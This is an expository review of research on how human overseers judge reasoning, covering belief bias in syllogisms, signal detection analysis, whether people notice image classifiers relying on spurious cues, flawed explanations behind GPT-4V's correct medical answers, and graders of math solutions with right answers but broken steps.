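| Kind | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
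| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

The third argument corresponds to a right answer with broken reasoning. Its conclusion is true, since coffee is addictive, but the premises don't establish it. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, the premises would still hold but the conclusion would be false. The students accepted this argument as often as the valid one above it.

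The effect of logic is the average acceptance of valid arguments minus that of invalid ones:

$$\frac{92+46}{2} - \frac{92+8}{2} = 19 \text{ points}$$

The effect of belief is the same calculation for believable and unbelievable conclusions:

$$\frac{92+92}{2} - \frac{46+8}{2} = 65 \text{ points}$$

Belief also mattered more when the argument was invalid. It raised acceptance by 46 points for valid arguments and by 84 points for invalid ones. Psychologists call this difference the interaction between logic and belief, and it recurred in two further experiments:

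| Experiment | Students | Effect of logic | Effect of belief | Belief effect, valid arguments | Belief effect, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 19 | 65 | 46 | 84 |
| 2 | 64 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 24 | 53 |
| 3 | 32 | 35.5 | 49.5 | 38 | 61 |

Half the arguments with believable conclusions were valid, and so were half of those with unbelievable ones. Believability therefore had an ecological validity of zero, in lens-model terms, and a perfect judge would have ignored it. In the three experiments, the pooled verdicts correlated with believability at about 0.66, 0.39 and 0.50, and with actual validity (the lens model's "achievement") at only 0.19, 0.35 and 0.36.

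In the later experiments, the bias was about as strong when students saw only the premises, without the news story, so the story does not explain the bias. The instructions in the third experiment stressed twice that students should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. Belief still had the larger effect, so the students are unlikely to have thought they were being asked whether the conclusion was true.

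### Three accounts of what the reader does

One explanation is that people accept a believable conclusion without examining the logic, and work through the premises only when the conclusion seems false. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. On this account, logic affects verdicts mainly when the conclusion is unbelievable, which produces the interaction. An overseer who worked this way would not check the reasoning behind an answer that seemed right.

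Evans and colleagues could test this idea because they had asked many of the students to think aloud. In about 40% of these records, students mentioned the conclusion but neither premise. In about another quarter, they started from the premises and worked towards the conclusion. If selective scrutiny caused the interaction, students should have turned to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. But the share who mentioned only the conclusion fell slightly, from 43% for believable conclusions to 38% for unbelievable ones.

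Starting from the premises helped but did not remove the bias. Students who did so still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 73% for those who mentioned only the conclusion. What people say aloud is an incomplete record of their thinking, and Evans and colleagues concluded that some of the comments were rationalizations. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses reading times instead to argue that people process logic and belief in parallel, and that those who notice a conflict between the two spend extra time resolving it.

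On another account, people do read the premises but stop reasoning too early. According to mental-model theory, a reader imagines a situation in which the premises hold and checks whether the conclusion holds there too. For the third cigarette argument, the reader might imagine some cheap, non-addictive cigarettes and some expensive, addictive coffee. The conclusion is true in this situation and also believable, so the reader accepts the argument without looking for another situation, such as one where expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things. If the conclusion were unbelievable, the reader would search for counterexamples. An overseer who reasons this way would follow each step of a trace and find it plausible, but would not ask whether it could fail.

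The third account is that readers' belief in the conclusion affects only how much evidence they demand before saying "valid", not how they examine the argument. Testing this account requires separating how well people tell good arguments from bad ones from how willing they are to accept arguments in general.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory provides that separation. The theory applies to any judgment made from noisy evidence, including medical diagnoses and verdicts of guilt (*Signal Detection Theory*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Suppose each argument seems to the reader to have a certain strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the perceived strengths of valid and invalid arguments overlap. The reader says "valid" whenever the perceived strength exceeds some threshold.

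Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two kinds, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is the reader's general readiness to accept or reject, which depends on where the threshold lies. If both kinds of argument have normally distributed strengths with the same spread, researchers can calculate sensitivity, written $d'$, from two acceptance rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of valid arguments the reader accepts, $F$ is the share of invalid arguments the reader accepts, and $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve.

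Consider an invented reader with a sensitivity of exactly 1. Invalid arguments have an average strength of 0 for this reader, and valid ones an average of 1. The reader sets a threshold of 1 for unbelievable conclusions and −1 for believable ones:

| Conclusion | Threshold | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelievable | 1 | 50% | 16% | 34 points |
| Believable | −1 | 98% | 84% | 14 points |

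Belief raises acceptance by 48 points for valid arguments and 68 for invalid ones, which is the familiar interaction. The gap between acceptance of valid and invalid arguments is therefore smaller when the conclusion is believable than when it isn't, although the reader tells valid from invalid equally well in both cases. The gap shrinks because acceptance of valid arguments nears its ceiling as the reader's threshold becomes more lenient, so further leniency mostly lets in invalid ones. Someone who compared only the gaps would wrongly conclude that the reader reasons worse about believable conclusions.

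Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that three decades of research had measured a shift in people's threshold for accepting an argument. They asked people to rate their confidence in each verdict, which shows what each person would have accepted at several thresholds. Plotting $H$ against $F$ at these thresholds gave a curve, whereas comparing percentage-point gaps assumes a straight line. The points for believable and unbelievable arguments lay on roughly the same curve, as they would if only the threshold had moved.

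*The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) lists the acceptance rates from that work. People accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable, and 68% and 32% when they were unbelievable. The formula gives sensitivities of 0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.94 for unbelievable ones. These are much closer than the raw gaps of 25 and 36 points, which look like a difference in reasoning. The threshold falls from 0.47 for unbelievable conclusions to −0.28 for believable ones.

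Another of the 2010 experiments produced the interaction using abstract arguments, so beliefs about the conclusions played no part. Half the arguments were valid, but the experimenters told one group that 85% were and another group that 15% were. The first group accepted 79% of valid arguments and 67% of invalid ones, a gap of 12 points. The second accepted 55% and 31%, a gap of 24 points. This strongly suggests that changes in leniency can create the pattern, but it isn't conclusive, because the groups may also have differed in sensitivity. The simple formula gives sensitivities of 0.37 and 0.62, and people who expected mostly invalid arguments may have read more carefully.

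### The replies

Klauer and Kellen objected in 2011 that the curve might not apply to plain "valid" or "invalid" verdicts, which most earlier studies had used. They defended an older model in which a reader either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses, and argued that belief bias is more than response bias.

They also pointed out that a lower threshold for believable arguments can be interpreted in two ways. Readers may demand less of those arguments, knowingly or not, or they may apply the same threshold to every argument but see the believable ones as stronger than they are. Both would produce the same verdicts.

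Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving 40 people only believable arguments and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief merely made all of a group's arguments seem stronger, the group would set its threshold to suit those arguments and the bias would disappear. But the bias remained. The group given believable arguments accepted 82% of the valid ones and 58% of the invalid ones, while the other group accepted 75% and 34%. In their fitted model, the threshold differed between the groups and sensitivity did not. Their inference fails, however, if people bring a fixed idea of what a convincing argument looks like, because the bias would then remain even if belief affected only apparent strength.

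*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) provides the largest body of evidence, a reanalysis of 22 data sets with confidence ratings from 993 people. The average reader distinguished valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether or not the conclusion was believable. Average sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

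That average combines more and less reflective people, whose results differed. For 182 participants, Trippas and colleagues also had scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each tempt people towards a wrong answer. The more reflective group, the 111 who solved at least one problem, had a sensitivity of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions but only 0.91 for believable ones. For the other 71, sensitivity was 0.49 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.55 for believable ones. The earlier *The SDT model of belief bias* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2013) similarly found that belief affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones.

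The same analysis yields weights much like those in the lens model, because signal detection with equal spreads is equivalent to a regression:

$$P(\text{"valid"}) = \Phi(\beta_0 + \beta_L L + \beta_B B + \beta_{LB} LB)$$

$L$ is 1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one, $B$ is 1 for a believable conclusion and −1 for an unbelievable one, and $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability. The weights $\beta_L$ and $\beta_B$ measure reliance on logic and belief, and $\beta_{LB}$ measures any change in sensitivity. The full model also has terms for test scores and individual differences. Across the 182 people, the weights for logic and belief were both 0.42. Combining these with the estimated effects of test group gives weights of about 0.58 for logic and 0.32 for belief among the more reflective readers, and about 0.26 for logic and 0.52 for belief among the rest.

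The original 1983 results are also hard to explain by a difference in threshold alone. The simple formula gives a sensitivity of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones in the second experiment, and 0.90 and 1.63 in the third. These figures are rough because they combine verdicts from students who each gave only one or two of each kind. Pooling can distort sensitivity. In an example from Trippas and colleagues, two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 but different thresholds appear to have a sensitivity of 0.76 when their verdicts are combined.

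The evidence indicates that people are much readier to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion, but that this belief has little average effect on their ability to judge the argument. It may impair that ability for careful readers and difficult arguments. Overseers of AI reasoning are likely to be careful readers of difficult arguments, so the small average effect is limited reassurance.

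### When overseers miss errors under right answers

An experiment that includes only flawed solutions can't show whether overseers who know the answer have stopped reading or have only raised their threshold for rejecting a solution. Suppose that overseers reject 84% of flawed solutions when they don't know the answer, but only 16% when they know the solution's answer is right. These are the invented reader's figures again, and they came from a shift in threshold with no change in sensitivity. The same shift would cut the rejection of sound solutions from 50% to 2%. Overseers who had stopped reading would instead reject sound and flawed solutions with right answers at the same rate.

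A lenient threshold may even be sensible. In the syllogism experiments, a believable conclusion was no evidence of validity, but a right answer usually is some evidence of sound reasoning. If $p$ is the share of right-answer solutions that are sound, and approving a flawed one is $k$ times as costly as rejecting a sound one, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{k(1-p)}{p}$$

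If sensitivity is 1, 90% of solutions are sound, and approving a flawed solution is as bad as rejecting a sound one, this threshold is −1.7. An overseer who used it would approve about 96% of the flawed solutions and still be making the best use of limited evidence. If approving a flawed solution is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the threshold rises to 0.6, and the overseer should approve only 27% of the flawed solutions, though that means rejecting about 35% of the sound ones. A high rate of missed errors can therefore come from poor reading, from reasonable reliance on the answer, or from treating the two mistakes as equally bad when they are not.

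## Spotting image classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label such as "wolf" to a picture. Unlike a written argument, it does not show its reasoning, so an overseer needs another tool to learn how it reached the label. This tool usually marks the parts of the picture that influenced the result. The label is then the outcome cue and the marked picture is the process cue. Researchers can also deliberately build a defect into a classifier, so that they know whether its reasons are good and can check whether people notice.

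### The husky and the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

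Researchers call this shortcut learning. The classifier learns to use a feature that accompanies the right label in its training data but is irrelevant to it. The link between snow and wolves is one such spurious correlation.

Test accuracy cannot reveal that a classifier uses a shortcut if the shortcut predicts every label in the test correctly. For example, a classifier that uses only the background to tell wolves from huskies is right whenever the background matches the animal. If every wolf in the test photographs stands in snow and no husky does, it scores 100%, and adding more such photographs could not distinguish it from a classifier that recognises wolves. A single photograph of a husky in snow could reveal the shortcut, because the classifier would label the husky a wolf.

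Developers usually test a classifier on data they set aside from the same collection as the training data. The test data often contain the same spurious correlations, so accuracy stays high until conditions change (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) deliberately changed the conditions. It placed ten kinds of clothing on photographic backgrounds that matched the kind of clothing up to 95% of the time, then tested with random backgrounds, which match 10% of the time. A classifier that used only the background would drop from as much as 95% accuracy to 10%.

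An overseer who compares classifiers only by their accuracy on data from the same source as their training data can even choose the worse one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two text classifiers to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first could use giveaways such as message headers and authors' names, many of which the researchers had removed from the second's training data. The first scored higher on posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%).

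### Before and after an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether 27 graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, would notice the wolf classifier's flaw. The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels, eight of them right. The two errors were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.

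The students then answered the same questions after seeing explanations of the same ten labels. The explanations came from LIME, a tool that divides a picture into patches, alters them in many combinations and estimates which patches most affect the label. Three evaluators read the students' answers to decide who had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
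|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Once these students saw the explanations, they gave considerable weight to how the classifier reached its answers. But the sample was small, and the students had already studied the problem they were looking for. No comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so being asked again may have caused some of the change.

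The choice of photographs also helped the students. Both misclassified photographs were exceptions to the snow pattern, so a student could work out the classifier's rule from its labels alone, and 12 students mentioned snow before they saw any explanation. In an ordinary test set with the same spurious correlation, all ten labels would have been right. The experiment doesn't show how many students would have distrusted the classifier in that case.

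### Would you sell this classifier?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran a broader study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* and concluded that people rely mainly on a classifier's labels. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the classifier's labels and heat maps showing how much each part of the picture influenced the label. They then rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

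The participants judged five versions of the classifier:

- a normal one;
- one trained on random labels;
- one whose final layer the researchers had reset to random values;
- a normal one applied to breeds it had never been trained to name;
- one trained on pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as beagles in a canyon and pugs on a highway.

Three methods produced the heat maps. Gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. SmoothGrad averages that measurement over noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one.

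Participants firmly rejected the classifiers with random labels, a reset layer or unfamiliar breeds, and most often gave the wrong labels as their reason. This is the most direct evidence that overseers neglect process cues, but it is weaker than it looks. A tester who sees a pug labelled as a Chihuahua doesn't need a heat map to reject the classifier. Only the background classifier could be right for the wrong reasons, because the researchers tested it on pictures with the backgrounds it had learned. The mean ratings for that classifier tell a different story:

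| Heat map | Normal | Same background for each breed | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | not reported |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | 1.94 |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the background classifier 1.5 and 1.8 points below the normal one. Most said the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. The strange backgrounds may also have made them suspicious, but that should have lowered the ratings with Integrated Gradients too, and those ratings did not drop. The maps therefore probably caused much of the drop. Participants gave even the normal classifier a low rating with Integrated Gradients, so they may have found its maps hard to read for both classifiers.

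With SmoothGrad, random labels lowered the rating by 2.5 points and the shortcut lowered it by 1.8. Participants therefore gave wrong labels more weight than a bad heat map, but they did not ignore the heat map, although some still recommended the background classifier. (The article also reports a median of 2 for SmoothGrad with random labels, which can't be right if the mean was 1.31.)

The study had no group without heat maps, so it can't show how people would have rated each classifier from the labels alone. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that participants could recognise the breeds themselves. It is unclear whether people would still rely on the labels if they couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

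### When the explanation is uninformative

Ignoring a heat map is a mistake only if the map is informative. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how informative these maps are. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added one of a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures for one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the added signal if putting it in a clean picture changed the label to that class more than 85% of the time. With a normal classifier, the label changed this way less than 10% of the time.

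They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal, using an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. These are the results for dog photographs that contained the tag:

| Heat map | Classifier relied on the tag | Classifier did not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
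| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it as when it relied on it. Their ecological validity as a sign of reliance on the tag was therefore close to zero, and a sensible overseer would give them little weight. The maps did better on hand X-rays, where their scores for the two kinds of classifier differed by 0.09 to 0.21. They did badly with the blurred background, where no method scored above 0.35 on any task even when the classifier relied on the blur.

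A heat map also can't highlight something that is missing from the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch that the researchers had added to the sheep pictures. It often labelled sheep without the patch as cows, and an ordinary heat map of such a picture didn't show why. Tracing the error back to the training pictures that most influenced it did reveal the patch.

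Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 article also includes a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, again from 1 to 5. Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, and some saw the training pictures that had most influenced the label. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a label depends on a concept that someone has chosen to test, such as a tag. A control group saw only the labels. The medians were:

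| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut classifier. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection.

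The warning lowered the median for the normal classifier in two of the four rows and for the shortcut classifier in one. It did not increase the normal classifier's lead over the shortcut classifier in any row. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, but this looks more like people becoming reluctant to recommend any classifier (response bias) than becoming better at telling good classifiers from bad (sensitivity).

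*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which 1,150 online participants learned to predict what image classifiers would do, including one trained on wolves and huskies. They predicted less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none, so they gave the explanations too much weight.

Better performance doesn't prove that people have understood an explanation, either. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses a study in which people tried to spot deceptive text. Heat maps improved their decisions, but so did maps that highlighted words at random. The reanalysis first estimates how much an explanation could help in theory, then examines how much people gained from it. A small gain is evidence that people neglected the explanation only when it could have helped them substantially.

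Researchers disagree about how uninformative these tools are. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal spurious correlations that nobody suspected. Newer tools search for shortcuts directly. The method in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks inside a classifier for features that it relies on but that rarely occur with the object. It found examples for freight cars and hummingbirds without human labelling. Even with a perfect tool, someone has to decide whether relying on a feature is acceptable.

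### Weighing the decision and its reasons

Recent experiments at the Dresden University of Technology tested that judgment. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), Müller asked 33 people to evaluate what they thought was an AI system that labelled railway scenes as dangerous or not. In fact, Müller had written the decisions and explanations by hand, so the two could vary independently.

Participants first said whether each decision was correct. They then saw five picture fragments that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised in the scene. Some sets were precise, for example five people walking on tracks when the scene showed a person walking on tracks. Others were irrelevant, such as people in red clothing. Participants then rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100. Averaged over "dangerous" and "not dangerous" decisions, the ratings were:

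| | Precise concept | Irrelevant concept |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the decision | 89 | 47 |
| Participant disagreed | 37 | 16 |

Ratings were 41 points higher on average when participants agreed with the AI's decision, and 31 points higher when the AI used a precise concept. The decision mattered more, but participants still cut the rating almost in half when the AI was right for an irrelevant reason. The concept made a bigger difference when participants agreed with the decision (41 points) than when they disagreed (21 points). The selective-scrutiny account of belief bias suggests the opposite, because it holds that people examine the reasons only when they dislike the result. However, ratings were already low when participants disagreed, so they had less room to fall.

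The two weights depend on the details of the experiment. Clothing is about as irrelevant as a reason can be, and a subtler flaw would have lowered ratings less. Participants also judged the decision just before giving the rating, which may have drawn their attention to the decision. Müller told them they could combine the aspects as they liked, so giving credit for a correct decision was not a mistake. When they explained their ratings, participants mentioned the concept in 88% of trials and the decision in 74%, although the decision affected the ratings more.

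In a follow-up, *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) found a more specific weakness. They showed 59 participants sets of five complete scenes that supposedly activated the AI in the same way as the scene it had classified. The AI was using the features that stayed the same across a set, but not those that varied. An instruction video warned participants that overly similar images raised doubts about whether the AI would work on other scenes.

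| Feature | Mean rating when it stayed the same | Mean rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Person's distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Scene background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the AI higher for using relevant features, and more so the more relevant the feature was. But they did not penalise it for using the background, which had nothing to do with the danger. For 40 of the 59 participants, a repeated background changed the average rating by less than five points. Another 14 preferred a repeated background, and only 5 preferred a varied one.

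When the person's distance from the tracks varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. They thus rated an AI that ignored distance but used the background as a shortcut higher than one that ignored both.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have judged whether the features in the pictures were relevant to danger, and ignored the background because it was not. An overseer who did this would reject a classifier that looked only at snow but might approve one that used both the snow and the wolf. Image models often seem to rely on such a mix. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that a significant proportion of the explanations for image models' decisions combined relevant and irrelevant concepts, although a language model,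 Gemini 3 Pro, judged which concepts were relevant.

The participants in both experiments were novices, and railway specialists might do better. But an identical background in five pictures is a very obvious shortcut. A real classifier might rely on sunny weather or rural scenery, which would be much harder to notice.

### Right diagnoses with wrong descriptions

Some systems now describe an image and argue for a conclusion, which gives overseers a written process cue instead of a heat map. *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested an early example, OpenAI's GPT-4V, on 207 multiple-choice questions from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each question, the model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to an answer.

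Nine physicians from different specialties answered the questions in their own field and then graded each part of GPT-4V's response. GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the physicians working without reference materials, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the physicians found a flaw in the explanation behind 35.5% of the model's right answers, or about 60 responses. The image description was wrong or incomplete in 27.2% of right answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. Some flaws were minor. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not realise that two pictures taken from different angles showed the same disease.

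The physicians had the official answers and explanations, so they knew when the model was right, and they still found many flaws. This is evidence that they did not completely ignore the model's reasoning. It does not show how many flaws they missed, because the researchers had no independent list of flaws and no group that graded without the answers.

The physicians probably missed some flaws. Across the nine specialties, those who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This suggests that finding errors takes much the same knowledge as answering the question, though the specialties may also have differed in how often the model made mistakes. A second physician graded 34 of the responses and agreed only moderately with the first about the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

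More capable models have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the image and 38% without it. Guessing would give 20%, and GPT-5 may have beaten that without the image by memorising some of the questions or learning which answers are common. They also found right answers supported by descriptions of images the model had never received. In *Medical thinking with multiple images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder cases with several images each. The best model chose the right diagnosis 57% of the time. Of 44 reasoning steps with errors, about three-quarters involved misreading an image.

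These mistakes can be difficult to spot because the description agrees with the answer. *Trick-or-Treat* (November 2026) tested models on medical photographs paired with X-rays. Models reported signs in the photograph that were not there but that fitted the diagnosis suggested by the X-ray. Everything in the text supports the diagnosis, so an overseer has to look at the photograph to discover the error.

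## Grading mathematics solutions with right answers and broken reasoning

Most adults can solve a school arithmetic problem and check someone else's solution line by line. With such problems, experimenters can break the reasoning but keep the right answer, and they know exactly what a careful reader should notice. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) did this with human and AI graders in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. Their experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing whether overseers rely on the answer and neglect the steps.

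### Four ways to break a solution

Sun and colleagues began with problems that had sound worked solutions, mainly from two standard collections: GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH. They altered these to produce 1,001 items with a right answer and broken reasoning, which they call Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) items. Each item has one of four flaws, in roughly equal numbers:

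| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reasoning | Deleted an essential step | The bicycle trip described below |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | A solution about hours of television adds 22 and 11 before working out either figure |
| Missing premises | Deleted a fact from the question but kept the solution | A solution uses a class size of 24 that the question never gives |
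| Circular reasoning | Had a language model assert the answer in academic-sounding prose | There must be 20 toy trucks because 20 is the number that fits |

In the bicycle item, Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The solution calculates that he had 60 − 20 = 40 miles left after the first stop and then gives 25 miles as the answer. The answer is right, but the last 15 miles, which must be subtracted from 40 to get it, appear nowhere in the solution.

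Two control sets showed how graders behaved when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. The first paired the original problems with their sound solutions. For the second, a language model wrote solutions that contained a plausible mistake and ended in a wrong answer.

Graders marked each solution from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (entirely correct, with no flaws in the reasoning), with six worked examples as a guide. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or below 3 for a flawed one. Because this treats a 2 and a 0 alike, the results measure whether graders found fault, but not how heavily they penalised it. For example, a grader who gave 2 to every flawed solution with a right answer and 0 to every one with a wrong answer would score 100% on both sets, even though the answer had affected the grades.

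### How people graded

Sun and colleagues recruited 195 US adults online with at least a high-school education. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three of each kind, from a pool of 240 items based on GSM8K. All twelve items came from different problems, so nobody graded a solution to a problem they had just solved. Participants earned $10 plus 10 cents for each correct item, and the task took a median of 38 minutes.

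| Task | Accuracy | Solutions called flawless |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 80.8% | – |
| Grading sound reasoning with a right answer | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Grading broken reasoning with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| Grading broken reasoning with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 19.7% |

The last column assumes that the coding rule, which the article states for the AI graders, also applied to people. On that basis, breaking the reasoning under a right answer lowered the share of "flawless" verdicts by about 58 points. Giving broken reasoning a right answer instead of a wrong one raised it by about 6. (Sun and colleagues emphasise a different gap of 6 points, between solving problems and grading VAIR items. That gap compares two skills and doesn't measure the influence of the answer.)

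These differences can be converted into lens-model weights. With equal numbers of the three kinds of solution, a regression of the verdicts on the soundness of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer gives standardized weights of about 0.55 and 0.06. The answer still has an ecological validity of 0.5 in this mix, because every sound solution has a right answer. Someone who graded by the answer alone would therefore have had an achievement of 0.5. The participants' achievement was

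$$r_a = G \, R_e \, R_s = 0.997 \times 1 \times 0.578 = 0.58$$

Here $R_e$ is 1 because the criterion is the soundness of the steps. Matching ($G$) is almost perfect, so the participants fell short almost entirely because of inconsistency rather than misplaced weights. That inconsistency includes disagreements between people and differences in how hard the flaws were to spot, because the calculation pools everyone's verdicts.

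These results are strong evidence against outcome dominance on easy problems. If the graders had looked only at the answer, they would have called the broken solutions flawless as often as the sound ones, but they did this much less often. The results also differ greatly from those on belief bias. In the syllogism experiments of Evans and colleagues, a believable conclusion raised acceptance of invalid arguments by 53 to 84 percentage points.

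### Steps that readers fill in

The exception was missing steps, which participants detected only about as often as chance. If that means 50%, and if the four flaws were equally common in the human study, as they nearly were in the full set, then participants caught about 83% of the other three flaws. They would have called 17% of those solutions flawless, slightly less than the 20% for solutions with wrong answers. Missing steps could therefore account for the whole 6-point effect.

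Some participants may have overlooked the gaps, and others may have noticed them but thought them harmless. Most readers of the bicycle solution can easily fill in 40 − 15 = 25, and a lenient teacher might call the solution merely terse. The worked examples included shuffled steps and a missing premise but no skipped step, so graders had to decide for themselves whether skipping a step counted as a flaw.

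Teachers disagree about this as well. In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) asked 30 physics instructors to grade two solutions with the same right answer. One explained its reasoning and contained two mistakes that cancelled out. The other listed equations with no explanation. The researchers had marked the mistakes, so the instructors didn't need to find them. Twelve instructors gave the explained solution the higher grade, 13 gave it to the unexplained one, and five graded them equally.

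Henderson and colleagues analysed six of the interviews closely. Five of the instructors credited students with correct thinking that they had not written down. One said that the student with the unexplained solution "had in mind exactly what I had in mind". Five of the six also put the burden of proof on themselves, taking marks off only when they had evidence of a mistake. The other required students to show evidence of understanding.

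*The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (2021) found that physics teaching assistants similarly scored a solution with minimal reasoning above one that revealed mistakes that cancelled out, and that they mostly kept grading this way after a training course. An overseer with this habit would reward a model for writing down less of its reasoning. The overseer would still consider the reasoning, but would count only visible errors and ignore missing support.

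### Why the 6-point effect is uncertain

Each percentage in the human study is based on about 585 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a right answer would run from about 1 to 11 percentage points. But each person graded several solutions, so the real uncertainty is probably greater, and measuring an effect this small precisely would take a much larger study.

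A bigger problem is that the two sets of broken solutions differ in more than their answers. The VAIR items have deletions, shuffled lines and empty assertions, while the solutions with wrong answers have ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic or the wrong formula. An argument that cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to count toy trucks may be easier to reject than a plausible slip. If so, the obvious flaws hid part of the right answer's effect, which is larger than 6 points. The effect is smaller if the VAIR flaws were harder to spot. Changing only the final number in each broken solution would isolate the answer's effect, but Sun and colleagues did this only with AI graders.

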